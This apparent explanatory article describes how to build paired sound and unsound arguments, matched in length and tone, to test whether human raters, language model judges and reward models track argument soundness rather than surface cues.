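# Contrast sets of sound and unsound arguments for testing argument quality scorers

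## What argument quality scores measure and why paired arguments test them

A contrast set for argument quality is a collection of paired arguments. In each pair, one argument is sound and the other is a near copy with a fault in the reasoning or evidence but the same length, tone and fluency. Researchers use these pairs to test argument quality scorers, meaning any person or system that rates arguments or chooses the better of two. If a scorer gives both versions the same score, that score does not depend on whether the argument is sound.

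### Scorers and their uses

Some scorers grade one argument at a time, say as low, medium or high. Others compare two arguments on the same topic and name the better one. People find comparisons easier to make consistently, and a statistical model can turn them into grades. The Bradley–Terry model, a common choice, assigns each argument a strength γ and sets the probability that argument i beats argument j at γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ). An argument of strength 3 should therefore beat one of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. Fitting the strengths to thousands of comparisons gives a ranking of the whole collection.

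Crowd workers and experts supplied the first ratings, and researchers then trained models to reproduce them. In *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019), Gretz, Friedman and colleagues at IBM Research collected crowd ratings for 30,497 arguments and built a neural network to rank them. Their network is a dedicated scorer, a model that only scores arguments. More recent work often uses a language model judge, a general-purpose model prompted with the argument, a definition of quality and an instruction to answer with a grade or a letter.

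Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues (2024), in *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models*, list search, business and education as uses for argument quality assessment; a search engine for arguments, for instance, has to rank the good ones first. Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026), in *ArgBench*, add debating machines and writing support. Essay grading is one of the older applications, and the rating collections catalogued in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) include persuasive essays, forum posts and transcribed speeches. Developers also use scorers to judge the output of language models. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, describe how developers feed both rubric scores and pairwise preferences back into training, so a scorer that gives polished but weak arguments high scores can end up training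 a model to write them.

### Three kinds of quality

Much of this research divides argument quality into three parts, following a taxonomy that Wachsmuth and other researchers published in 2017. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) summarises the taxonomy.

- Logical quality, or cogency, concerns the premises. They should be acceptable (worthy of belief), relevant (they bear on the conclusion) and sufficient (they are enough to draw it).
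- Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness, is how far the argument persuades its audience. It depends on the author's credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, fitting language and the order of the points.
- Dialectical quality, or reasonableness, is how far the argument helps people settle a disagreement. The audience has to accept its use, it has to move the discussion towards agreement, and it has to answer the main counterarguments.

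"Sound" here means logically good in the sense of the first item, with premises that are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. Logicians use the word more strictly. They call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of validity on its own: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the strength of the argument depends on whether Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are in fact true.

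The strict sense of "sound" fits everyday argument badly. An argument from a large drug trial to "the drug probably works" is invalid by the logician's test because the trial can't make the conclusion certain, even though the premises may strongly support it. A circular argument with a true premise is sound by the same test, but it gives a doubter no reason to change their mind.

A fallacy is a recognisable pattern of reasoning in which the premises seem to support the conclusion but do not. Fallacies can be effective, which is why people use them. So a high score for effectiveness is no evidence that an argument is sound, and a single score for overall "quality" could reflect either effectiveness or soundness.

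### Why agreement with human ratings is not enough

Researchers usually check a scorer by comparing its scores with people's scores. Language models now do moderately well on this check. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, gave 12 open-weight models (models anyone can download) 13,952 pairs of debate arguments that crowd workers had already compared. The models answered a separate question for each of the three kinds of quality, choosing "A", "B" or "tie". The best, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, matched the crowd worker's answer on 53% of pairs. Random guessing would have matched on 36%, and always answering "A" on 47%. The rankings built from the model's choices correlated with the human rankings at about 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect match.

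These figures warrant caution, partly because only one crowd worker judged each pair, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed. Ocampo and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.493, which looks better than it is because random guesses get 0.286 in the same comparison, when they should score near zero. The agreement rate is within 0.3 percentage points of 53% for logic, rhetoric and dialectic alike, as one would expect if the model or the crowd answered all three questions from one general impression, though this does not prove that they did. The models also belong to older families, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

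A stronger model with a precise rubric does better. In *ArguAgent*, Kleiman, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a classroom tool that scores short science arguments from 0 to 4 and uses the scores to form discussion groups. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the human consensus score exactly on 68.7% of 179 test answers, which researchers had written in the style of middle school students. Trained human coders matched one another exactly 74.2% of the time on a smaller batch.

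People often agree much less than that, particularly about persuasiveness, where agreement can be close to the 50% expected by chance. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two expert annotators judged which of two legal arguments would more likely persuade a judge, and they agreed on 100 of 180 pairs (56%). Raters in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) also agreed on 56% of persuasiveness comparisons.

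Even if the raters agreed perfectly and a model matched them perfectly, this would not show that the model's scores track soundness, because the raters may be responding to something else. Yang and colleagues make the general point that high agreement can mean raters have converged on surface cues, such as length or a confident tone, which they can notice without following the reasoning.

Even careful raters may measure something other than soundness. The rubric of Kleiman and colleagues awards level 3 to an answer with a claim, evidence and reasoning that connects them. One of their level 3 model answers is that a water balloon changed shape in a video, "so the bowling ball must change too", perhaps too little to see. All the coders agreed on the score, and it was correct under the rubric, but the balloon is weak evidence about a bowling ball. The conclusion happens to be true, for reasons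 the answer barely mentions. The score measures whether reasoning is present, so a scorer could match it perfectly without evaluating whether the reasoning is sound.

Collections of real arguments cause a further problem, because the sound arguments in them tend to be longer and better written too. People who think carefully often write carefully. If the sounder argument is also the longer one in 90 pairs out of 100, a program that only counts words will pick the sounder argument in those 90 pairs, and its results will look excellent. Cooper and colleagues warn of this problem in their own collection of 951 expert-rated critiques of philosophical and political arguments. The long critiques that they wrote themselves are almost always strong and the model-written ones are disproportionately weak, so they suspect that a judge could do well "in meaningless ways".

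One remedy is to cap argument length, as the IBM collection in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) did to reduce length bias in the human labels. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) gives the cap as 36 words and notes that this leaves little room for deep reasoning. The cap also controls only for length, so fluency, tone and vocabulary can still correlate with soundness.

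A correlation between length and score doesn't prove that a scorer is biased towards length. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six model judges graded answers against a rubric, and within a single question the correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74 for every judge. The longer answers to a question had also covered more of the rubric. When one family of writers produced answers of about 230 characters and another of about 520, their average scores were practically equal (0.875 and 0.868). Ordinary data confound length with content, so they can't by themselves establish a length bias or rule one out.

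In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) ran 192 debates on British politics between 13 students and nine language model set-ups built on GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. They ranked the 22 debaters separately on persuasiveness and logic. For persuasiveness, 3,234 crowd workers compared excerpts from the transcripts. For logic, they used formal debating rules, under which a debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own.

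The nine model set-ups took the top nine places for persuasiveness. First place on logic went to a student who had ranked 15th with the crowd. The crowd's favourite, a GPT-4o system with several cooperating agents and a retrieval tool, came 13th on logic.

Robinson and colleagues point out that each model decided for itself whether it had lost, so a stubborn debater could rank high in the logic ranking without arguing well. They also did not test whether the gap between the rankings exceeds chance. The result shows that a debater can win by the rules without winning over the audience, but not which debaters argued soundly, because nobody checked the arguments against an outside standard.

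### Contrast pairs and where they came from

Experimenters can avoid this problem by editing texts instead of collecting them. If they change one property and leave the rest alone, any change in the score must come from that property. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests the effect of length this way, padding some answers with filler, which makes them longer but no better, and cutting others short, which makes them shorter and worse. A judge that rewards length alone will choose the longer text both times, while a judge that responds to quality will choose the full answer over the cut one and will not favor the padded one. The Claude model in the test came closest to the second pattern, leaning slightly against the padded versions and choosing the complete answer over the truncated one 96% of the time.

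A contrast pair does the same for soundness. Take these two sentences:

> The clinic gave the drug to 200 of its 400 patients, picked at random, and they recovered two days sooner than the rest, so the drug probably speeds recovery.

> The clinic gave the drug to 200 of its 400 patients, chosen for their fitness, and they recovered two days sooner than the rest, so the drug probably speeds recovery.

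The two arguments have the same number of words, the same structure and the same confident conclusion. The second is unsound, since fitter patients would probably have recovered sooner even without the drug. A scorer that responds only to length, numbers, connectives or a scientific tone cannot tell them apart. It is hard to write hundreds of such pairs without introducing a second difference, so the pairs need to be checked.

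Linguists have long used minimal pairs, two words that differ in a single sound, to show that the sound matters in a language. The idea took its present form in language technology in three papers from 2019 and 2020, none of which was about argument quality.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive and positive ones as negative. The workers had to keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Often they needed to change only a few words, such as "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". A neural network trained on the original reviews labelled 79.3% of the originals correctly but only 55.7% of the rewritten ones. It had learned to use features, such as a film's genre, that correlated with praise or blame in the original reviews. When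 trained on both kinds of review, it labelled 81.7% of the originals and 92.0% of the rewrites correctly.

The term "contrast set" comes from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020). The paper criticizes ordinary test sets, which researchers split off from the same collection as the training data, so they share its quirks. In one well-known collection of sentence pairs, for example, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in pairs where one sentence follows from the other. A model can exploit this pattern and still pass the test.

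Gardner and colleagues asked experts to make small edits to existing test items, usually ones that changed the right answer, without looking at any model's output. They did this for ten collections, and in each one a leading model scored lower on the edited items, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. The researchers' own scores fell by only 0.4 to 6.8 points on the four collections where they tested themselves, which suggests that the models' lower scores were not simply due to harder items.

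The smallest drop came on a set of claims and opinions about them, the material closest to argument. Changing "Should uniforms be worn at school" to "Should uniforms be banned at school" turns an opinion against the claim into one in favour. That edit tests whether a model can tell which side an argument is on, but it doesn't change the argument's quality. Gardner and colleagues also state that a contrast set can show that a model fails, but a pass does not prove that the model has the ability, because nobody can write every possible edit. This limit applies to every later use of the method.

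*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) supplied the other half of the design. Its method, CheckList, is adapted from software testing and includes two kinds of edit. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as swapping one place name for another in a tweet about an airline. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Google's commercial sentiment model failed 20.8% of the place name tests and 34.6% of the tests that added a negative phrase.

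A test of soundness needs edits that introduce a flaw and control edits, which reword a similar amount of text but leave the argument as sound as it was. In the clinic example, changing "picked at random" to "picked for fitness" introduces a flaw and should lower the score. Changing it to "chosen by lot" is a control edit and should not change the score. A scorer that lowers the score for both versions is responding to the edit rather than the flaw.

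## How to build a pair in which only soundness differs

### One argument and four unsound twins

Here is an invented argument that later school start times raise attendance:

> Last year 12 county schools moved their start time an hour later. Their attendance rose by three points, while attendance at 12 similar schools that kept the old hours did not change. So later start times probably raise attendance.

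The argument is sound in the everyday sense. If a mild winter or a county campaign against truancy had caused the rise, attendance should also have gone up at the other 12 schools. The comparison has weaknesses, since the schools that changed their hours may also have had keener head teachers, but the conclusion is qualified with "probably".

An editor can spoil this argument in at least four ways without changing its length (37 words) or its calm tone. One is to delete the comparison and fill the space with a harmless detail:

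> Last year 12 county schools began starting an hour later. Their attendance rose by three points, and the county's attendance office published the figures for all 12 schools in June. Later start times therefore probably raise attendance.

What remains is post hoc reasoning, or "after, therefore because". A scorer can catch the fault without special knowledge of schools if it considers what else might have raised attendance that year. *Jumping to a Conclusion* (Walton and Gordon, 2009) treats the pattern as an argumentation scheme, a reusable form of everyday argument that comes with critical questions for testing it. The premise of this scheme is that A and B are correlated, and the conclusion is that A causes B. The critical questions are whether the correlation is real, whether it is more than a coincidence, and whether some third factor causes both. The comparison schools help to answer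 the last two questions, but the detail about the attendance office does not.

Another edit replaces the evidence with bare assertion:

> Suppose 12 county schools moved their start time an hour later and their attendance rose three points, while attendance did not change at 12 similar schools that kept the old hours. Then later start times probably raise attendance.

Here the writer predicts the result of a study that nobody has run and then uses the prediction as evidence. A reader who doubts the conclusion has no more reason to accept the prediction than the conclusion itself. A careful reader can catch this without outside knowledge, because the argument still contains the numbers and the comparison.

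The third twin rests on a false premise:

> Last year all American schools moved their start times an hour later. Their attendance rose by three points, while attendance at similar Canadian schools that kept the old hours did not change. So later start times probably raise attendance.

If the premises were true, they would support the conclusion. But American schools made no such nationwide change, and a scorer needs that fact to catch the error. A scorer that checks only the step from premises to conclusion will find nothing wrong, so the experimenter has to tell it whether the truth of the premises counts. The falsehood also has to be detectable by the scorer. Changing "12 county schools" to "14 county schools" might make the premise false, but no scorer could detect the error.

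The last edit leaves the evidence alone and changes "probably" to "always" in the conclusion that later start times raise attendance. One year's figures from 24 schools in one county can't support that, and the scorer has to notice that the claim goes further than the evidence. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways of overclaiming: widening what a claim covers and stating it with more certainty. This edit does both, so it can test for overclaiming in general but can't show which of the two changes a scorer missed.

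The premises of a sound argument must be acceptable, relevant and sufficient. The missing comparison and the stretched conclusion leave the premises insufficient, while the bare assertion and the false premise make them unacceptable. None of the four edits makes the premises irrelevant, so to test relevance an editor could attach a conclusion that has little to do with the evidence. Walton and Gordon quote a textbook example in which theft and robbery are increasing, so "we must reinstate the death penalty immediately".

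### Choosing seeds and editing them

Editors should not pick the starting arguments, or seeds, by their own sense of what will make a good example. Gardner and colleagues recommend listing the abilities to be tested, drawing seeds from an existing test set, and then editing each seed to target an item on the list. They found that about a person-week was enough to produce roughly 1,000 edited items for many of their collections.

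Sound arguments that resemble fallacies are harder to find. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, had two annotators read 183 texts from the "no fallacy" class of four fallacy collections. Only three of the texts correctly used the same argument scheme as one of the fallacies. The others were arguments of a different kind or not arguments at all. Even when the researchers hand-picked 25 promising candidates, the annotators accepted only 10. Anyone who wants to pair sound and unsound appeals to expert opinion, for example, will probably have to write the sound ones.

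Singh and colleagues worked in the opposite direction from the school example, starting with fallacious comments and having a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write a sound counterpart to each. To repair a hasty generalisation, the model had to replace the anecdote with a larger and more systematic sample; softening the conclusion with "might" did not count. To repair an appeal to a false authority, it had to name a relevant expert instead and give only the minimum credential, leaving out years of experience and famous institutions, which would have made the sound version more impressive as well.

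They also told the model to write each counterpart from scratch, because a classifier that calls a lightly edited fallacy fallacious may be responding either to the scheme or to words left over from the original. This is a good reason when the scorer sees one text at a time and the researcher counts false alarms. It is weaker when the researcher compares the scores of two versions, because words that appear in both can't explain a difference in score. Two arguments written independently also differ in many small ways besides soundness, so small edits are usually the better choice for a paired test of a quality scorer.

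Language models can produce thousands of edits, but many fail. In *Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), six models tried to change the correct answers to clinical questions with minimal edits. Only 228 of their 900 attempts (25%) were valid, and more than half of the failures left the correct answer unchanged. If such an edit enters a contrast set, the argument labeled unsound is still sound, and a scorer that correctly gives both versions the same grade appears to have missed a flaw.

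The success rate depends heavily on the task and the procedure. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) describes model-written edits meant to damage the logic of scientific papers. Annotators judged that 90% of the edits compromised the paper's soundness, but that only 79% were minimal.

Chen and colleagues divided the work among three unrelated families of models. One wrote the edits, a second checked them and a third supplied the judges under test. This keeps a model from grading its own writing and makes the writer and the judge less likely to share a blind spot.

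### Matching length and fluency

Chen and colleagues had a model edit single scientific sentences. They told it to change the length by no more than 10%, keep the register, leave all facts and numbers alone, and make only one kind of change. Automatic checks rejected about a quarter of the pairs, most of them for breaking the length limit.

Limiting how much an edit changes a sentence's length doesn't control whether the sentence gets longer or shorter. Among the pairs that survived, edits that widened a claim changed the length by a median of 5.0%, and edits that made it more certain changed it by 5.3%. But 64% of the widening edits made the sentence longer, compared with 39% of the certainty edits. A program that always picked the shorter sentence as the better one would have been right on about 64% of the widening pairs. If every unsound version had been one word longer, the same program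 would have scored 100%. The builder should aim for equal length or, failing that, make the unsound version longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half.

Fluency and tone are harder to measure than length. Singh and colleagues compared sentence counts, readability and markers of formal style between their sets of texts, but only as diagnostics, not as grounds for discarding items. Another precaution is to have someone polish both versions without knowing which is sound. Their paper contains some evidence for this from Touché 2026, a public fallacy detection contest that supplied its sound arguments in several wordings. A neural classifier wrongly flagged 26% of these arguments as fallacious in a plain rewrite and 37% in a version whose rewriter had known the fallacy labels, apparently because that knowledge affected the wording.

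### Control edits

In the school argument, changing "did not change" to "stayed the same" would be a control edit. Control edits can go wrong too. Chen and colleagues planned six kinds and ended up with three: changing the formatting, changing the register and reordering clauses. They dropped one of the other three, adding hedging words, before the experiment because a hedge changes the strength of a claim.

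Two more kinds of edit, which lengthened the sentence, failed when people checked them. The model had padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but make a claim of their own. In the first batch of 46, a majority of annotators thought that 67% of the padded pairs differed in how far they went beyond the evidence. Three rewrites of the instructions did not fix this, but an automatic filter for a fixed list of such phrases brought the figure down to 11%. Even then, one of the three annotators objected to 32 of the 46 pairs, arguing that describing something more precisely changes what the sentence claims about it. The researchers had no rule to settle this, so they dropped both kinds of edit.

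Losing them weakens the test somewhat, because length is the surface cue that most worries people who use language model judges, and this experiment could not include a control edit meant to lengthen the text.

Singh and colleagues used a different control. For each fallacious comment, their model wrote two new arguments on the same topic, in the same style and at about the same length. One used the original fallacy's scheme correctly, and the other used a different scheme. If a classifier makes mistakes only because the texts are machine-written or unusually careful, it should misclassify both in the same way. If it mainly labels the argument that shares the original scheme with the original fallacy's name, it is responding to the scheme.

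### Blind label checks

The person or model who made an edit knows what it was meant to do, so someone else has to check whether it worked. In the study by Chen and colleagues, three annotators each labelled all 478 pairs. They saw the two sentences in random order beside the evidence, with nothing to show which was the original or what kind of edit to expect. They decided which sentence, if either, claimed more than the evidence allowed, and they had to quote the words that went too far. The quotations let the researchers check whether two annotators who chose the same sentence did so for the same reason.

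The researchers decided in advance to keep a kind of edit only if pairs of annotators agreed on at least 75% of its items. Overall agreement was 85%. The majority confirmed the intended flaw in 246 of the 288 pairs that were supposed to contain one, so about one edit in seven had failed despite passing the automatic checks. The least successful kind of edit restated a single observation as a general fact, for instance by changing the tense, and only 26 of those 45 edits worked. The annotators mostly agreed with one another about these edits, but often they agreed that nothing important had changed. A builder should therefore report the success rate as well as the agreement.

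Checkers can also become careless, especially when nearly every item has the same answer. Singh and colleagues guarded against this by planting eight known fallacies among 72 supposedly sound arguments. Their three annotators caught seven, seven and six of the eight, and a majority confirmed 67 of the 72 (93%) as sound. A separate panel checked a sample of 40 arguments that used a different scheme and confirmed only 77.5%. If 7% of the "sound" versions contain a flaw, even a perfect scorer will appear to make some mistakes.

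Even careful readers disagree about whether some arguments are flawed. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, annotators disagreed on 40% of the edits to conclusions. One source of disagreement was the insertion of the word "significant", which readers can take as a statistical claim or as ordinary emphasis.

### The surface-only test

Even well-checked pairs can contain wording that reveals which argument is unsound. In the school set, "suppose" marks the bare assertion, "always" marks the overclaim, and the twin with the false premise lacks both of the original's numerals. These cues don't matter in a single pair, but across 200 pairs made the same way, a program could learn that arguments containing "always" are the bad ones and score well without following any reasoning.

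Builders can look for such leaks by training a classifier on surface features alone. Chen and colleagues used three simple classifiers. The first used only the length of the text. The second used ten counts, including punctuation, digits, capitals and hedging words. The third used short runs of characters, which capture style and some vocabulary. None of them had the evidence as input, so none could detect whether a claim went beyond it.

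The researchers kept texts from the same source together when they split the data for training and testing, because otherwise a classifier could learn to predict the label from the source. They also retrained each classifier on shuffled labels to check that the procedure did not produce good results by accident. In a clean set of pairs, the classifiers should be right about half the time.

The researchers then ran the test on five public datasets for evaluating language model judges and reward models (models that score answers during training). The surface-only classifiers recovered between 55% and 67% of the labels on four of the datasets. The range excludes the fifth, HelpSteer2, because it contains ratings of single answers and has no pairs.

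| Dataset | Labels recovered from surface features alone |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |

According to Chen and colleagues, RewardBench's builders tried to keep the preferred answer from being longer than the rejected one, so that a model could not succeed by favoring long answers. The control overcorrected. In the released data the preferred answer is longer in only 40.3% of pairs, so always choosing the shorter answer is correct on 59.7%, just 2.7 points below the best surface-only classifier's 62.4%. Surface-only accuracy was closest to chance on RM-Bench, whose builders wrote each answer at three levels of style and paired answers across levels, so that the better answer is sometimes plainer and sometimes more elaborate.

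These datasets contain chatbot answers to many kinds of requests, and few of the answers are arguments. The figures also don't show that any particular judge relies on surface cues. People may have preferred the longer answers in MT-Bench because they were longer or because they were better, and Chen and colleagues say they cannot tell which. But a judge that agrees with 62% of the RewardBench labels does no better than a program that ignores what the answers mean.

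Chen and colleagues also emphasize the difference between testing answers in pairs and testing them one at a time, which had made the leak look small. Their table only partly supports this. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the results range from 0.07 to 0.30 for single answers and from 0.10 to 0.35 for pairs, and RewardBench and RM-Bench leak less in pairs. Still, a builder should run the test in the format in which the scorer will be used.

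If the test finds a leak, the kind of classifier that succeeded suggests how to fix it. A length leak requires new edits of equal length, while a vocabulary leak requires more varied pairs. For a vocabulary leak, the school set would need some sound arguments in which "always" is justified, some that open with a harmless "suppose", and some overclaims that keep the word "probably".

### The charitable reader

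Many philosophers doubt that short arguments can be labelled fallacious. In *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015) describe a dilemma they call the Fallacy Fork. If post hoc reasoning means concluding that A must have caused B simply because B came later, it is plainly an error, but hardly anyone reasons that way. If it means concluding only that A plausibly caused B, people do it all the time and are often right.

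Their example is a person who eats some mushrooms and feels sick a few hours later. Blaming the mushrooms is sensible, because mushrooms can contain toxins that cause nausea. It is less sensible if the person is prone to airsickness and is on a plane that has just taken off. The argument has the same form in both cases, and only the unstated background knowledge differs. Boudry has since described looking for clear fallacies in real life and finding few, in a passage reprinted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

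The objection applies to the school argument without its comparison. Most readers know that teenagers struggle to get up early, and they may assume that attendance rarely jumps by three points on its own. With those premises, "later start times probably raise attendance" is a fair conclusion. A scorer that gives this version nearly the same grade as the original may be allowing for the unstated premises rather than missing the gap.

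A paired test needs only a ranking, which partly answers the objection. A charitable reader can bring the same background knowledge to both versions, but the original also includes the comparison, so it should still rank higher, if only slightly. The objection is therefore a bigger problem for tests that require a verdict of "sound" or "fallacious" on a single text, or a large difference in score, than for a test of which version is better.

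Critical questions also help in building a pair, because the editor can use them to name what an argument is missing. Walton's catalogue has more than 60 argumentation schemes, and *An Explainable Framework for Misinformation Identification via Critical Question Answering* (2025) notes that their critical questions challenge both the facts and the logic of an argument. In *Detecting Argumentative Fallacies in the Wild*, Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2023) count an argument as fallacious only if at least one critical question has no satisfactory answer.

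They wrote 14 short arguments on this principle, one valid and one fallacious for each of seven schemes. In one pair, the valid argument cites a professor of virology for the claim that sneezing can spread viruses, and the fallacious one cites Stephen Hawking, introduced as an expert on AI, for the claim that AI could end the human race. The two arguments also differ in topic and in how controversial their conclusions are, so they are not strictly a contrast pair, but the same principle applies to building one.

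In the school example, the question left open is whether some third factor explains the rise. Once the editor has identified it, a better edit suggests itself. Changing "did not change" to "did the same" gives this sentence:

> Their attendance rose by three points, while attendance at 12 similar schools that kept the old hours did the same.

Attendance now rises by the same amount with and without the later start. The evidence therefore points to another cause, and readers can no longer defend the argument by drawing on what they know about sleepy teenagers. The edit is also very similar to the control edit, "stayed the same", which makes it hard to detect from surface features.

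Editors still need judgment when they use critical questions. A 37-word text leaves most of the questions unanswered even when the argument is good, and the original never rules out those keener head teachers. Some fallacies also fit the catalogue poorly. Singh and colleagues could match only five of their eight types directly to a scheme, and false dilemma was not one of the five. The editor should therefore choose one question that the sound version answers and the unsound version does not, and leave the other questions equally open in both.

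The remaining safeguard is to drop pairs on which the checkers disagree. If competent readers disagree about whether the twin is worse, the scorer should not lose marks for either answer. This probably removes only a small share of deliberately written fallacies. Singh and colleagues cite an earlier collection in which experts found 12 of 237 comments to be "fallacy-like but valid". But the dropped pairs are likely to be the subtle ones, so the pairs left are easier to judge than real arguments. A high score on them means that the scorer can detect flaws that people readily agree on.

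### Pair accuracy and score gap

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the scorer ranks the sound version higher, with ties counting half:

> pair accuracy = (wins + ½ × ties) / number of pairs

Because ties count half, a scorer that gives every argument the same grade gets 50%, the same as guessing.

Suppose a scorer prefers the sound version in 120 of 200 pairs and the unsound version in the other 80. Its pair accuracy is 60%. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) is about 53% to 67%. The scorer is probably better than a coin toss, but perhaps not by much. If a surface-only classifier gets 58% on the same pairs, the scorer's 60% is hardly evidence that it follows the reasoning.

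This calculation assumes 200 unrelated pairs. If the builder made four twins from each of 50 seeds, the results for each seed will tend to be similar. If the scorer is always either right about all four twins or wrong about all four, the 200 pairs provide no more information than 50. The interval then widens to about 46% to 74%, which includes 50%. Chen and colleagues account for this by resampling whole seeds at random many times, with repeats allowed, recalculating the result each time and taking the interval from the spread.

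Gardner and colleagues use a stricter measure, contrast consistency, which gives credit only when a model is right about every item in a set. Here, a scorer would have to rank the original above all four of its twins. Random scoring would achieve this for one seed in five.

The score gap is the average score of the sound versions minus the average score of the unsound ones. It measures how far scores drop when an argument is flawed, while pair accuracy measures only how often they drop. A scorer that rates every unsound version a hundredth of a point below its sound version has a pair accuracy of 100% but a score gap of only 0.01.

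Some of the gap may come from the editing itself, and the control edits measure that part. If the sound originals average 7.2 on a scale of 0 to 10, the unsound twins 6.4 and the control versions 6.9, the raw gap is 7.2 − 6.4 = 0.8. Harmless editing accounts for 7.2 − 6.9 = 0.3 of that, which leaves 0.5 for the flaws. The original's score cancels out, so the corrected gap is the difference between the control version and the unsound twin, 6.9 − 6.4. The subtraction is fair only if the two edits are similar in size and kind. The corrected gap is best calculated for each seed separately and then averaged, which also gives the figures needed for an interval.

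Chen and colleagues count changed verdicts instead of averaging score changes, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. If control edits raise half the scores by a point and lower the other half by a point, the average effect is zero even though the scorer is unstable. Invariance is how often the verdict stays the same after a control edit, and sensitivity is how often it changes after a real one. Chen and colleagues report both because a scorer that gives every argument the same verdict has perfect invariance but no sensitivity.

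## Ordinary readers judging sound and fallacious versions

Most argument quality scores start from human ratings, so it matters what influences those ratings. Researchers gave people matched good and bad arguments decades before anyone tested a language model this way. Three especially useful lines of research varied the believability of the conclusion, the fairness of a move in a discussion, and the amount of evidence behind a claim.

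### Valid arguments and believable conclusions

People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, a tendency that psychologists call belief bias. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, separated it from logical reasoning by giving valid and invalid arguments both believable and unbelievable conclusions. Here is one of their sets, with "cheap" in place of "inexpensive":

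| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |
| Invalid | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |

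All four arguments use the same few words. The two arguments for the believable conclusion differ only in their premises, where "cigarettes" and "addictive things" swap places. After the swap, every addictive thing could be an expensive cigarette, so the conclusion no longer follows.

The participants were students at Plymouth Polytechnic in England. Most of them read the premises inside a passage of about 80 words, written like a news article. The instructions told them to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion had to follow. The percentages of "yes" answers were:

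| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

A row would read 100, 100, 0 and 0 for readers who followed only logic, and 100, 0, 100 and 0 for readers who judged only whether they agreed with the conclusion. The students' responses fell between these two patterns. In the first experiment, validity raised acceptance by an average of 19 percentage points and believability raised it by 65. In the other two, validity raised it by about 35 points, and believability by about 39 and 50.

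The averages hide a large difference between believable and unbelievable conclusions. In the first experiment, students accepted 92% of believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises. They accepted unbelievable conclusions 38 percentage points more often when they followed than when they did not. A test with only believable conclusions would therefore have suggested that these students could not tell valid arguments from invalid ones at all. If every valid argument had a believable conclusion and every invalid one an unbelievable conclusion, the students would have scored 92%, but a reader who ignored the premises could have scored 100%.

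The second experiment ruled out some simple causes of the pattern. It stayed much the same in a group that saw the premises without the surrounding passage, a group that thought aloud, and a group that gave no explanations. In the third experiment, the instructions put more emphasis on logical necessity, but students still accepted two thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

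The think-aloud recordings suggest that careful reading reduces the bias without removing it. In about a quarter of the recordings, students worked from the premises to the conclusion. These students rejected valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions 30% of the time, compared with 70% for students who mentioned only the conclusion. They accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions 54% of the time, compared with 73% for the other group.

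Psychologists disagree about why logic affects people's judgments more when a conclusion is unbelievable. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. One is that people check the logic only when they dislike the conclusion. The other is that people misunderstand logical necessity and accept a conclusion that the premises allow but do not prove. Evans and colleagues doubted the first explanation because students were only slightly more likely to go on to the premises after an unbelievable conclusion than after a believable one (31% of recordings against 27%). They also noted that their "unbelievable" conclusions were only mildly unbelievable, rated about a point below the middle of a 7-point scale.

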